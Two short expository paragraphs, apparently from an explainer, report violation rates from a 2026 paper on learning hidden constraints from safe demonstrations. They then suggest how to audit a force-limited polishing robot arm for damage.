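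When nobody can write the constraint down, a program can try to learn it from examples of acceptable behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests this on tasks with a hidden true constraint. On four goal-reaching tasks, the measured violation ranged from 0.140 to 0.209 with an earlier method and from 0.042 to 0.093 with the paper's method. Because the violation didn't reach zero on any of the four, even a filter that enforced the learned constraint perfectly could allow some violations of the true one.

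To find such errors, an auditor has to measure the harm itself rather than the constraint function. For the polishing arm, the auditor would inspect finished parts for damage and check the force with a second sensor. The most useful parts to inspect are those polished close to the force limit, because the optimiser tends to work there and a small error in the limit can cause damage.
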